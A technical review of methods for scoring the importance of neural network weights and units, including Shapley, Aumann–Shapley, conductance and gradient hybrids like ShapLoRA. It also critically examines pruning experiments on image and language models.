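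Chen and colleagues also prove that the diagonal version selects the same weights as the full Hessian if the gap in score between the last selected weight and the next one is large enough. Among billions of weights, neighbouring scores are probably far too close for this to hold. Their measurements are more informative, showing that the two versions agreed on 89% of the top 5% of weights on slices of the model small enough for the full Hessian.

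Scoring can require more compute than the training it serves. For Llama, selection took 6.5 GPU-hours and the final fine-tuning took 0.9. The limits listed in the paper include the method's reliance on one local step, its use of a substitute for curvature, and its separate choice of weights and examples, which may not produce the best pair. Scoring also needs memory proportional to model size, and the researchers have not tested larger models, longer training or training on human preferences.

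### Growing all the weights together

A path through weaker networks can reveal changes that derivatives at the complete network miss. Let t rise from 0 to 1, and multiply every weight by t, so that the network grows from empty to complete. The Aumann–Shapley value of a weight adds up its effect along the way:

A(i) = w_i × the integral, from t = 0 to t = 1, of ∂v/∂w_i measured at the weights t·w.

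Aumann and Shapley developed the idea in 1974 for games with infinitely many tiny players. To apply it to a network, one can cut every weight into a huge number of equal slivers and add all the slivers in random order. When a fraction t of them has been added, almost exactly a fraction t of each weight is present. *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls this a perfect sample. The next sliver of w_i changes the payoff by the sliver's size times the derivative with respect to w_i at t·w, and summing these changes over all the slivers of w_i gives the integral above.

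*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) popularized the same formula for input features under the name integrated gradients. In this version, the input moves from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to its actual value while the weights stay fixed.

Aumann–Shapley values satisfy efficiency, which means they add up to v(w) − v(0), the payoff of the full network minus that of the empty one. By the chain rule, the payoff v(t·w) changes with t at a rate equal to the sum of w_i × ∂v/∂w_i over all weights, with the derivatives evaluated at t·w. Integrating this sum from t = 0 to t = 1 gives v(w) − v(0), and integrating each term gives A(i). The argument requires the payoff to change without jumps along the path, but it allows isolated kinks, such as those where a ReLU unit switches on.

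For a ReLU network with L layers of weights and no biases, the integral has a simple solution. Multiplying all the weights by t multiplies the outputs of the first layer by t, those of the second by t², and the network's output by t^L. No unit switches on or off, because multiplying a sum by a positive number does not change its sign. The derivative of the output with respect to any weight is multiplied by t^(L−1), and the integral of t^(L−1) from 0 to 1 is 1/L. Hence

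A(i) = (1/L) × w_i × ∂f/∂w_i.

This formula gives exact Shapley values in deep linear networks. With ReLU units, it instead gives exact Aumann–Shapley values, from one forward and one backward pass. The two kinds of value differ for f = ReLU(w1 + w2) with weights 3 and −2, because the path does not pass through the network that contains only w2, where the unit is off.

The same scaling explains why the curvature formula fails in deep networks. As all the weights grow together, the derivative for weight i changes at the rate (Hw)_i, which at t = 1 is (L − 1) times the derivative. The curvature formula therefore reduces to (3 − L)/2 times the weight-gradient product. This is correct for one or two layers, zero for three, and has the wrong sign for four or more. A crude version of the path takes the derivatives only once, with all weights scaled by t = ½, and multiplies them by the full weights.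 It gives the exact values for any quadratic payoff without second derivatives. For f = w1·w2·w3 with all weights equal to 1, it gives each weight 1/4, while the curvature formula gives 0 and the exact value is 1/3.

The closed form also extends to the loss. Suppose that the network has a single output and the payoff is a smooth function of it. Substituting the output t^L·f into the integral shows that each weight receives

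A(i) = [v(N) − v(∅)] × w_i × (∂f/∂w_i) / (L·f).

The derivative of the loss no longer appears, so the values don't vanish when the network fits an example perfectly. But each layer still receives 1/L of the total, as in deep linear networks.

### Credit by size

Along the path, the output of the saturating example is 1 − ReLU(1 − 2t − 6t), which rises to 1 at t = 1/8 and stays there. The derivative with respect to each weight is 1 up to that point and 0 afterwards, so the Aumann–Shapley values are 2 × 1/8 = 1/4 and 6 × 1/8 = 3/4. These values improve on the gradient at the complete network, which is 0 despite the change in output, but they give the larger weight three times as much credit as the smaller one, whereas the Shapley values are equal.

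| Payoff | Shapley values | With curvature | Aumann–Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1·w2 + w3, weights 2, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 1 |
| w1·w2·w3, weights 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − w1 − w2), weights 2, 6 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 | 1/4, 3/4 |
| ReLU(w1 + w2), weights 3, −2 | 2, −1 | 3, −2 | 3, −2 |

Owen's formula for the Shapley value averages over random networks in which each weight is present with probability t. For each t, the Aumann–Shapley value instead uses a single network in which every weight has a fraction t of its strength. In the saturating example at t = ½, the random networks have an average output of 3/4, because both weights are missing at once a quarter of the time, while the half-strength network has an output of 1. The two methods agree when the payoff is a sum of products and no weight appears twice in the same product,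 as in the first two rows.

A larger input doesn't always receive more credit. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x1, x2), with x1 and x2 growing from zero to 1 and 3. Along the straight path, x1 is always smaller and alone determines the result, so it receives all the credit, whereas the Shapley value gives each input 1/2. They consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. Liu and colleagues are more critical and regard the straight path as a shortcut that can misstate the contributions of individual features.

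For network parameters, the choice between Shapley and Aumann–Shapley values depends on whether a part can be weakened or only deleted. Suppose we replace the weight of 6 in the saturating example with three parallel weights of 2. Any of the four weights is now enough on its own, so each has a Shapley value of 1/4, and the three new ones together have 3/4, where the single weight had 1/2. The Aumann–Shapley values were already split 1/4 to 3/4, and that split doesn't change. In general, a filter's Aumann–Shapley value, unlike its Shapley value, is the sum of its weights' values however they are grouped, because scaling all the filters together is the same as scaling all the weights together. But Aumann–Shapley values include a filter's effect at partial strength, such as 10%, which is of little use to someone who can only keep or delete the whole filter.

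This does not contradict the uniqueness of the Shapley value. Shapley's symmetry property requires equal values in the saturating example, but Sundararajan and colleagues require equal credit only for variables that are interchangeable in the function and have the same size. This weaker requirement does not apply to the example, where the sizes are 2 and 6. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight path is the only single path that always meets it.

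Most modern networks have biases or other components that rule out the closed form, so one has to compute the gradient at many points along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are enough for input features. Weights can be harder because of normalisation layers, which rescale signals to a standard size. Shrinking all the weights that feed directly into such a layer hardly changes its output until they are close to zero. Almost all of these weights' effect then falls near the start of the path, where evenly spaced evaluations can miss it.

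### Conductance

When the players are hidden units instead of weights, the usual path method is conductance, which *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) introduced. The weights stay fixed, and the input x grows in a straight line from a baseline x′. Let s run from 0 to 1 along this line. The conductance of a hidden unit y for input feature j is

(x_j − x′_j) × the integral, from s = 0 to s = 1, of (∂F/∂y) × (∂y/∂x_j),

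where F is the network's output. The two derivatives together describe the part of the feature's effect on the output that passes through y. Adding up the conductances for all input features gives the unit's total conductance. By the chain rule, this is

the integral, from s = 0 to s = 1, of (∂F/∂y) × (dy/ds).

A unit's total conductance thus adds up the changes in its activation, each multiplied by the output's sensitivity to that activation at that point. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) points out that this makes conductance a path method on the hidden layer, where the activations follow a generally curved path as the input moves from x′ to x. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) uses the same equivalence to calculate total conductance with standard gradient operations. The calculation moves the input in small steps, multiplies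 the change in each unit's activation by the gradient at that step, and adds up the results. The conductances of all the units in a layer sum to F(x) − F(x′) if the whole signal passes through that layer.

Suppose two units carry the signals 2x and 6x, and the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x − 6x). As x grows from 0 to 1, the output stops rising at x = 1/8, so the units' conductances are 1/4 and 3/4. These are also the Aumann–Shapley values of the weights 2 and 6, because scaling up the input has the same effect here as scaling up both weights together.

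In a ReLU network without biases, a baseline of zero makes the integral unnecessary. Scaling the input scales every activation and doesn't turn any unit on or off, so a unit's conductance is its activation times the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. This product also equals the sum of weight times gradient over the unit's incoming weights, which is L times the sum of their Aumann–Shapley values.

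Conductance attributes the change in output between two inputs to individual units, so a unit whose activation stays constant along the path gets no credit, even if the network would fail without it.

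## Taking gradients inside sampled subsets

The Shapley value averages over networks with missing parts. Neither the curvature correction nor the path correction uses these networks. Permutation sampling does, but each evaluation gives only one player's marginal contribution.

A hybrid of the two approaches draws a random coalition, removes all other players, and runs one forward and one backward pass through the remaining network. Multiplying each remaining weight by its gradient estimates the marginal contribution of every player in the coalition at once, and these estimates are averaged over many coalitions. Measuring the contributions directly would take one evaluation for the coalition and another for each of its members.

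In the product example, f = w1·w2 + w3 with weights 2, 3 and 1. In the coalition {w1, w2}, weight times gradient is 6 for both weights. In {w1, w3}, it is 0 for w1, because w2 is missing, and 1 for w3. These values are the exact marginal contributions because the payoff is linear in each weight.

### The multilinear extension

The theory behind the hybrid comes from Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*. Give each player i a number x_i between 0 and 1, and let the player be present with that probability, independently of the others. The multilinear extension F is the expected payoff:

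F(x) = the sum, over all coalitions S, of v(S) × (the product of x_i over all i in S) × (the product of (1 − x_j) over all j not in S).

If every x_i is 0 or 1, only one coalition is possible and F equals that coalition's payoff. Each term of F contains either x_i or 1 − x_i exactly once, so F is linear in each variable. Its derivative with respect to x_i is therefore F with x_i = 1 minus F with x_i = 0, which is player i's expected marginal contribution to a random coalition of the others. When all the others have the same inclusion rate q, this derivative is the e(q) that Okhrati and Lipani estimate by sampling. Integrating e(q) from q = 0 to q = 1 gives player i's Shapley value.

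To see why, let every player arrive at an independent, uniformly random time between 0 and 1. All orders of arrival are then equally likely. If player i arrives at time q, each other player has already arrived with probability q. Averaging over i's arrival time weights every q equally, as the integral does.

For the product example, F = 6·x1·x2 + x3. Its derivative with respect to x1 is 6·x2, which at x2 = q is the earlier e(q) = 6q and integrates to the Shapley value of 3. Its derivative with respect to x3 is always 1. For the saturating example, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − w1 − w2) with weights 2 and 6, F = x1 + x2 − x1·x2. At x1 = x2 = q, both derivatives are 1 − q, which integrates to 1/2.

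Other ways of averaging over q give other scores. Owen (1975), in *Multilinear extensions and the banzhaf value*, showed that the derivative where every rate is 1/2 is the Banzhaf value, an alternative to the Shapley value. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) describes the general case. Each probability distribution over inclusion rates defines a score with the standard properties other than efficiency, which only the uniform distribution gives.

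*Come Together, But Not Right Now* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied Owen's formula to low-rank adapters. It treated each layer's whole adapter as one player and measured differences in payoff instead of using gradients. In an image model fine-tuned to recognise textures, the top 4 of 12 layers accounted for 69% of the total contribution.

Their training method, CoTo, spreads the contributions more evenly. It switches each adapter on with a probability that rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training and then stays at 1. The model therefore trains on the same kinds of coalition that Owen's formula averages over. This partly answers the objection that Shapley values depend on networks nobody trained. With only 12 players, computing exact values would also have been feasible.

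### Which error sampling removes

Averaging over coalitions removes the weight-gradient product's coalition error but not its tangent error. The table gives the hybrid's values with signed products and the Shapley weighting of coalitions:

| Network | Weights | Gradient at the complete network | Hybrid | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1·w2 + w3 | 2, 3, 1 | 6, 6, 1 | 3, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 1 |
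| ReLU(w1 + w2) | 3, −2 | 3, −2 | 3, −1 | 2, −1 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − w1 − w2) | 2, 6 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |

In the second network, the hybrid corrects the estimate for w2, because the ReLU unit is off when w2 is alone. It does not correct the estimate for w1, because w1's tangent still overstates the drop when both weights are present.

In the saturating example, the output is flat whenever at least one weight is present, so gradient times weight is zero in {w1}, {w2} and {w1, w2}. The slope is nonzero only in the empty network, where there is no weight to multiply it by. Sampling more coalitions cannot change this result. The multilinear extension has the right slopes, but the network's gradient is the slope of a different function, which agrees with the extension only when every player is fully present or fully absent.

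Sampling works much better when saturation results from many small players. Suppose ten weights of 0.3 feed the same kind of unit, so that f = 1 − ReLU(1 − their sum). The complete network is saturated, so all its gradients are zero. But in coalitions of up to three weights, the sum is at most 0.9, so the slope is 1 and gradient times weight gives each weight's correct contribution of 0.3. The only error occurs in coalitions of four, where each weight still adds 0.1 but has a gradient of zero. The hybrid gives each weight 0.09, close to its Shapley value of 0.1.

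Averaging over coalitions also helps when the payoff is the loss of a fully trained network, whose gradients vanish. In the earlier model that predicts w1 + w2, with both weights equal to 1 and a correct answer of 2, each weight's product with its gradient is zero in the complete network. When one weight is missing, the other's product is 2, so the hybrid gives each weight an average of 1. This is half its Shapley value of 2, and the missing half is exactly the diagonal curvature term that Optimal Brain Damage calculates. If N equal weights add up to the correct answer, the hybrid assigns a fraction (N − 1)/N of the total payoff, so the error is almost zero with thousands of weights.

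### ShapLoRA

Zhao and colleagues use a hybrid of this kind in *ShapLoRA* to decide where a language model's adapters need the most capacity. They write each weight matrix's adapter as a sum of components, which are the players. Each component consists of a number λ, a column of weights a and a row of weights b. *FT-MDT* (2025), a paper on extracting decision trees from medical texts, had already given much the same reasons for using Shapley values and path integration.

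With L as the loss, the score of a component in coalition S, its "Shapley sensitivity", is

|λ × ∂L/∂λ| + the average of |a_j × ∂L/∂a_j| over the column + the average of |b_j × ∂L/∂b_j| over the row,

with all gradients taken while the components outside S have their λ set to zero. The final score is the average over the sampled coalitions.

The first term alone is the usual first-order estimate of the effect of removing the component. Because the component is the product of λ, a and b, the signed products for a's entries also sum to λ × ∂L/∂λ, as do those for b's. The other two terms therefore repeat this information, divided by the number of entries, which is usually in the thousands. They matter only if large positive and negative products within a column or row nearly cancel.

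The procedure has four steps:

1. Add 16 components to each weight matrix and fine-tune them until the loss on held-out data stops improving.
2. Draw five masks at each of the nine inclusion rates 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9, and pair each mask with its complement. This makes 90 masks, and every component is present in exactly 45 of them.
3. Compute the scores on validation data and discard the lower-scoring half of the components.
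4. Start again with newly initialised adapters that have the resulting number of components in each matrix, and fine-tune those.

LLaMA-3 8B has 3,584 players, spread across seven matrices in each of 32 layers. Permutation sampling would take 3,584 evaluations for a single order, compared with 90 forward and 90 backward passes here. Because of the last step, no scored component remains in the final model. The scores affect the result only through the number of components they leave in each of the 224 matrices, so large errors in individual scores need not harm it. On two question-answering tasks, the query and key matrices, which help determine where the model attends, lost the most components, while the value matrices kept most of theirs.

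Across five question-answering tasks and two sets of mathematics problems, ShapLoRA had an average accuracy of 72.1. DoRA, the best rival method, averaged 70.6, and ordinary low-rank adapters averaged 68.7. AdaLoRA, which also prunes components by weight-gradient products, averaged 69.3. Each method trained between 22.5 and 23.2 million weights. Zhao and colleagues describe the accuracies as medians over five runs, but at least one doesn't fit this description. One task has 500 test questions, so the median of five runs must be a multiple of 0.2, but ShapLoRA's reported accuracy on it is 82.9.

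### How much the masks contribute

The comparison with AdaLoRA does not isolate the effect of the masks, because AdaLoRA prunes gradually during training and does not start again afterwards. DoRA is even less comparable, since it changes the form of the adapter instead of choosing components. More useful evidence comes from variants of ShapLoRA that change one part of the procedure:

| Version | BoolQ | PIQA | MMLU | Average |
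|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 90 masks | 82.8 | 84.5 | 58.7 | 75.3 |
| No masks | 81.8 | 83.6 | 57.9 | 74.4 |
| 18 masks | 82.2 | 83.3 | 57.6 | 74.4 |
| 900 masks | 82.8 | 84.5 | 58.8 | 75.4 |
| Scores from training data | 82.1 | 83.7 | 57.5 | 74.4 |
| Gradual pruning | 82.8 | 84.6 | 58.6 | 75.3 |
| Scores from weight size | 81.0 | 82.1 | 56.8 | 73.3 |

Only the version without masks isolates the effect of masking. It uses the same products, computed at the complete model, and loses about 0.9 points on average. The versions with 18 and 900 masks test how many masks are enough. The others change the data or the pruning schedule, and scoring by weight size removes both the gradients and the masks.

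On BoolQ and PIQA, AdaLoRA scored 79.2 and 82.1, a combined 6.0 points below ShapLoRA. ShapLoRA without masks makes up 4.1 of those points, so the masks account for only about a third of the advantage. Computing importance scores on training data lowers performance as much on average as dropping the masks. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which also fits the fact that gradients tend to vanish on data a model has learned well.

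Eighteen masks were no better than none. This is odd because the scores are stable across random seeds, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 among three sets. If the sampling noise averages out in the usual way, scores from 18 masks should still have correlations of roughly 0.8 to 0.95, so they should keep much of the benefit. Differences of about a point may therefore partly reflect chance in the final fine-tuning, and the paper doesn't report the spread across runs. The masks probably help a little, but three tasks are weak evidence.

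### Absolute values and masked components

Because ShapLoRA takes absolute values, its scores have no sign and do not add up to the payoff. For example, suppose f = w1·(1 − 2·w2), with both weights equal to 1. Adding w1 raises the output from 0 to 1 when w2 is absent and lowers it from 0 to −1 when w2 is present, so its Shapley value is 0. Adding w2 changes nothing when w1 is absent and lowers the output by 2 when w1 is present, so its Shapley value is −1. With absolute values, the hybrid gives both weights a score of 1, so w2, which is harmful, looks as valuable as w1, whose average contribution is 0.

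Methods usually take absolute values because average gradients vanish after training. This reason is weaker for reduced models, which are generally not at a minimum of the loss, so their signed products need not vanish. Zhao and colleagues do not test a signed version.

ShapLoRA's averaging of scores introduces another bias. A masked component has λ = 0, which makes all three terms of its score zero, since the gradients for a and b are proportional to λ. The paper's equation 10, as printed, includes these zeros in the average. This is an inference from the formula. Zhao and colleagues do not report it, and their code may treat masked components differently.

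At inclusion rate q, a component is present in a fraction q of the masks, so its score becomes the average of q × e(q) instead of e(q), even if every product is exact. For w1 in the product example, the integral of q × 6q is 2, and for w3 the integral of q × 1 is 1/2. The ratio of their scores is 4 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. With ShapLoRA's nine rates, it is 3.8 to 1.

The masks that contain a given component are larger than average, because a mask drawn at rate 0.9 contributes to the scores of nine tenths of the components and a mask drawn at rate 0.1 to only a tenth. Dividing each total by the number of masks that contain the component doesn't correct this, because that number is 45 for every component. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) discusses a related obstacle for measured payoffs. If every player is present with probability 1/2, independently of the others, the same sample can be used for all players.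 This gives the Banzhaf value, but the approach does not carry over to the Shapley value, which requires a mixture of rates.

The tilted weighting gives a score from the family that *Beta Shapley* (2021) introduced for valuing training data. Two parameters set the weight of each coalition size, and increasing only one of them tilts the weights, as *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) notes. Counting masked components as zero corresponds to parameters 1 and 2, up to a constant factor. If a payoff of 1 requires s players, each of them then receives 2/(s + 1) instead of the Shapley value of 1/s, according to a formula in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*. Players that depend on many others gain the most proportionally.

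The tilt lowers the scores of players with many substitutes, because they contribute mainly to small coalitions. In the example with ten weights of 0.3, each weight's hybrid score falls from 0.09 to about 0.03, on a scale where a weight that always adds 1 scores 1. Dividing each mask's scores by its inclusion rate before averaging would remove the bias but add noise, because the few components in a mask drawn at rate 0.1 would count nine times as much as those in a mask drawn at 0.9.

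Correcting the bias might not improve the pruning. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* cites studies in which Beta Shapley values and weighted Banzhaf values (which use a single inclusion rate) often did better than Shapley values in practical tasks. ShapLoRA discards half of the components, so models that keep more than half are arguably the most relevant. The tilted weighting puts three quarters of its weight on inclusion rates above 1/2, compared with half for the Shapley value.

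### Gradients at a random strength

A gradient method can correct the tangent error by setting player i's strength to a random α, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and differentiating the payoff with respect to α. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the average of this derivative over α is the payoff at full strength minus the payoff at zero, which is the exact marginal contribution.

In the saturating example with w2 absent, the derivative for w1 is 2 when α is below 1/2 and 0 when it is above. The average is 1, which is the correct contribution. With w2 present, the derivative is 0 for every α, which is also correct. Averaging the two cases gives the Shapley value of 1/2.

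The drawback is that each backward pass gives the right derivative for only one player, because all the others must be fully present or fully absent. If both weights in this example have independent random strengths, their average derivatives are 1/12 and 1/4 instead of 1/2 each.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses uniform gradient sampling to search for circuits, small parts of a network that are enough for a particular task. The players are the 32,491 connections between components of GPT-2 small. For each connection, the method maintains an estimated probability θ that it belongs in the circuit. On each input, the method gives the connection a random strength with probability θ(1 − θ), which is at most 1/4, and otherwise keeps or removes it completely. It then updates θ using the derivatives at the random strengths.

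One test task was completing sentences with the name of the person who receives an object. Uniform gradient sampling found a circuit of 385 connections, 52% fewer than the smallest comparable circuit from ACDC, which measures the effect of removing connections one at a time. Uniform gradient sampling also did better than a method that scores each connection by a single gradient estimate. That second comparison supports taking gradients at random strengths but doesn't isolate their effect, because uniform gradient sampling also updates its probabilities repeatedly as the circuit takes shape.

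The probabilities are not Shapley values, because the search also penalises the number of connections it keeps. Like stochastic parameter decomposition, it therefore does not divide credit between parts that can replace each other.

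## Whether the scores predict the effect of removing parts

The usual way to test a ranking is to remove parts in order of score, without retraining, and measure the network's performance after each removal. If performance falls steeply when the highest-scoring parts are removed first, the scores identify parts the network depends on. Pruning requires scores that identify parts the network can do without, and the evidence for this is a slow fall when the lowest-scoring parts are removed first. A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

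The test removes parts one at a time in order of score, so it covers only n + 1 of the 2^n coalitions. Only the order of the scores matters, so squaring a set of positive scores would not change the result, even though the squared scores would no longer satisfy efficiency. The test also doesn't measure how close an estimate is to the exact Shapley values, because a different ranking may outperform the exact one. It favours scores computed with the same form of removal and the same measure of performance as the test. Sampled Shapley values usually match on both, because researchers compute them from the same payoff that they later track. Gradient scores can't use the same measure of performance when that measure is accuracy, because accuracy has no useful derivative.

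### Filters that Inception-v3 can't do without

Ghorbani and Zou scored the filters of Inception-v3 by permutation sampling on half of a set of 50,000 images and tested the ranking on the other half. Removing the 10 highest-valued of the 17,216 filters reduced accuracy from 74% to 38%, removing 20 reduced it to 8%, and removing 30 reduced it to chance level. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy.

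Removing random filters is a weak baseline, because the average filter accounts for only about 0.004 percentage points of accuracy. The top filters also tend to be in early layers, whose output all later layers depend on. Removing random filters from those layers would be a stronger baseline.

Conductance, the path method for hidden units, is a more serious rival:

| Experiment | Intact network | Shapley values | Conductance |
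|---|---|---|---|
| Filters removed before Inception-v3 is guessing | – | 30 | about 60 |
| Carousels recognised after removing 10 filters | – | 20% | 64% |
| Carousels recognised after removing 20 filters | – | 8% | 40% |
| Accuracy on a balanced set of faces after repair | 84.9% | 91.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy on ordinary images after removing filters that an attack exploits | 74% | 67% | 53.2% |

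The first comparison is uneven because Ghorbani and Zou computed conductance on 100 images but drew the batches for the Shapley values from 25,000. They describe the two methods as needing about the same computation, at 19 and 21 hours, but they calculated each filter's conductance separately. A single backward pass gives the gradients for all filters at once, so 100 images with 50 steps each need only about 5,000 passes. Conductance could have used all 25,000 images with far less computation than the Shapley values took.

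The carousel experiment is fairer, because both methods used 25 images. The payoff was recall for carousels alone. The researchers first set aside the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. They tested the rankings on 25 other images. After 10 removals, the network still recognised 5 carousels with one ranking and 16 with the other, a gap too large to be chance. For carousels and three other classes, removing filters by Shapley value also lowered recall faster than removing them by leave-one-out effect, weight size or strength of response. Removing the top 40 filters for a class left overall accuracy intact.

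In the face experiment, Ghorbani and Zou removed filters from the other end of the ranking to improve SqueezeNet, a gender classifier that was much less accurate for Black women than for other groups. They computed Shapley values for accuracy on half of a test set with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and removed the filters with the most negative values. On the other half, accuracy for Black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%. Removing filters by conductance gave a smaller overall improvement and took 105 removals, many more than with Shapley values. An absolute gradient score could not have identified the harmful filters, because it has no sign. Ghorbani and Zou did not compare the repair with the obvious alternative, fine-tuning on the same labelled faces.

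In the last experiment, an attacker adds faint noise to an image so that the network mistakes it for a randomly chosen class. The payoff was the attack's success rate minus accuracy on ordinary images. Removing the 16 highest-valued filters reduced the success rate from almost 100% to 0.1%, while choosing filters by conductance required 20 removals and reduced accuracy on ordinary images more. Subtracting ordinary accuracy in the payoff probably explains some of that difference, because it lowers the scores of filters that ordinary images require. Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that an attacker who knows which filters are missing can design a new attack that works.

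The way a network is trained also affects how steeply its performance falls as filters are removed. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second SqueezeNet with dropout, switching off each filter half of the time. Its filters had Shapley values closer to zero. Its performance held up when almost half of the filters were removed, starting with the lowest-valued, but removing the 30 highest-valued filters still ruined its performance.

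### Pruning with little data

Ancona and colleagues tested the lower end of the ranking. They took VGG16, an image classifier, and removed the filters of one layer at a time, lowest score first, while the other layers stayed complete. After each removal they recorded how far the test loss had risen above its original level. The average of these increases over all layers is the area under the loss curve, and smaller areas are better:

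| Ranking | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| First-order product | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Size of the weights | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Random order | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| How often the unit is active | 0.30 | 0.56 |

The first-order product here is the absolute value of a unit's activation times its gradient, computed for each example. It was hardly better than a random order on CIFAR-10 but clearly useful on Fashion-MNIST.

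The area gives equal weight to every stage of the removal, from one missing filter to an empty layer. Shapley values also give equal weight to every coalition size, so the area is an unusually favorable measure for them. A gradient computed at the complete network gives little information about a layer that has lost most of its filters. Only the first quarter of each curve matters to someone who plans to remove a quarter of the filters.

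In a second experiment, closer to that situation, Ancona and colleagues used just 100 images for scoring and pruned layer by layer, without fine-tuning. They removed 25% or 50% of the units from a CIFAR-10 classifier and 20% or 40% from one that distinguishes 200 kinds of birds. Shapley values gave the best results in all four cases. Random pruning came second at 25% on CIFAR-10 but did badly on birds, where the first-order product came second after an average result on CIFAR-10. Sampling was practical because only the later layers have to run again. Scoring one layer with five random orders and 100 images took between 4 and 22 seconds.

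The advantage shrinks as more data becomes available for fine-tuning. Mittal and colleagues reported in 2019 that networks recover equally well after pruning by any criterion, including random choice, if they get enough data and training time. Ancona and colleagues observed the same convergence. Stier and colleagues' small digit classifiers also behaved similarly under most rankings until few neurons were left. A good score therefore matters most when retraining is impossible or impractical, and a comparison made after long fine-tuning is a poor test of the scores.

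### Units that help some inputs and harm others

The Shapley value rankings in these experiments use the mean plus twice the standard deviation. Ancona and colleagues make this correction to account for units that help on some examples and hurt on others, and they found that it gave significantly better results.

Suppose one unit lowers the loss by 1 on a tenth of the images and raises it by 0.1 on the rest. Its mean value is 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01, and its standard deviation is 0.33. A second unit lowers the loss by 0.02 on every image. If units are ranked by the mean, the first unit is removed before the second, and removing it could ruin performance on a tenth of the data. The corrected scores are 0.67 and 0.02, so the second unit is removed first.

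The success of this correction is evidence against using the Shapley value as a pruning rule. The test measures average loss, and by linearity the plain mean is already each unit's Shapley value for average loss. If a different ranking keeps that loss lower, the Shapley ranking isn't the best one. Sampling error may be part of the explanation. With 100 images, the first unit's mean of 0.01 has a standard error of 0.033, which is too large to tell whether the unit helps or harms on average, so keeping it is safer.

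The sign of a unit's mean Shapley value is still informative when the value has the same sign for most examples. When Ancona and colleagues removed the units with negative means from untrained networks, accuracy on handwritten digits rose from about 10% to 50% in the best of five networks.

### Comparisons on language models

Studies of language models rarely compare all three kinds of score. Ding and colleagues compared predicted contributions with leave-one-out effects when removing layers, and *ShapLoRA* compared gradients with and without masks. *SHIFT-LLM* (2026) used six criteria for removing layers, including the rise in perplexity after removing one layer and a first-order estimate of the change in loss, but no Shapley value. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) used estimated Shapley values to decide how heavily to prune each layer,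 which is less drastic than removing whole layers.

Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, use only leave-one-out effects. They mask one attention head at a time and measure the rise in loss on a few hundred reasoning problems. To limit the influence of outliers, they split the problems into three or five groups and take the median rise across the groups. They then convert each head's effect to a factor between 1 and 10, multiply the absolute values of the head's weights by it, and delete the weights with the smallest products across the whole model. The feed-forward blocks get the average factor of the heads in their layer.

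The only rival method was Wanda, which multiplies each weight's size by the strength of its input signal. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3-8B on mathematics (GSM8K), yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA) and science questions (ARC-Challenge):

| Weights removed | Method | GSM8K | StrategyQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.5 | 69.5 | 81.1 |
| 10% | Wanda | 59.5 | 65.0 | 68.7 |
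| | Head masking | 71.5 | 65.5 | 74.2 |
| 20% | Wanda | 72.1 | 60.5 | 43.9 |
| | Head masking | 65.4 | 63.1 | 70.8 |
| 50% | Wanda | 1.7 | 51.7 | 8.5 |
| | Head masking | 0.5 | 6.9 | 30.1 |

Head masking did better in most cases with 10% or 20% of the weights removed, but some of these scores are hard to trust. Wanda's mathematics score rose by more than 12 points when the amount of pruning doubled. A score of 6.9% on yes-or-no questions is far below chance, so most of the answers must not have been in the required form. On Mistral-7B, accuracy on the science questions fell from 55.2% to 33.4% with 20% of the weights removed but was back up to 52.6% with 50% removed. The tests evidently measure the ability to finish with a readable answer as well as the ability to reason.

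The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the head scores either, because it lacks a version that deletes the smallest weights without using the scores. Sheth and colleagues list this among the missing baselines. They also tried removing whole heads in order of their measured effects, but this worked badly, with sharp losses after a few wrong deletions. The leave-one-out effects were therefore more useful for adjusting another score than for choosing heads to delete.

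Other studies test how well gradients predict measured effects. A common experiment replaces one activation with its value from a different prompt and records the change in output. *RelP* (2025) reports that for the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Large, the usual gradient estimate of this change had a correlation of 0.006 with the measured change. A modified backward pass that used the same amount of computation had a correlation of 0.956. The tangent error can therefore make a gradient score useless, but a modified backward pass can avoid most of that error.

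*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) ranks attention heads and feed-forward blocks and measures how much of a model's performance the highest-ranked parts preserve. On four tests of subject-verb agreement, the first-order product scored between 1.10 and 1.26, almost the same as integrated gradients. On four arithmetic tests, integrated gradients scored between 0.91 and 1.20, while the first-order product scored 0.14 on all four. The identical scores suggest that the first-order ranking failed completely on arithmetic, so a gradient score that works on one task may be useless on another.

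### When other parts take over

Even a perfectly measured leave-one-out effect can be misleading, because when one part of a language model is removed, others often compensate. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) removed groups of attention scores that compensate for each other in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. A corrected gradient estimated the joint effect of removing each group better than either the ordinary gradient or the sum of the individually measured effects.

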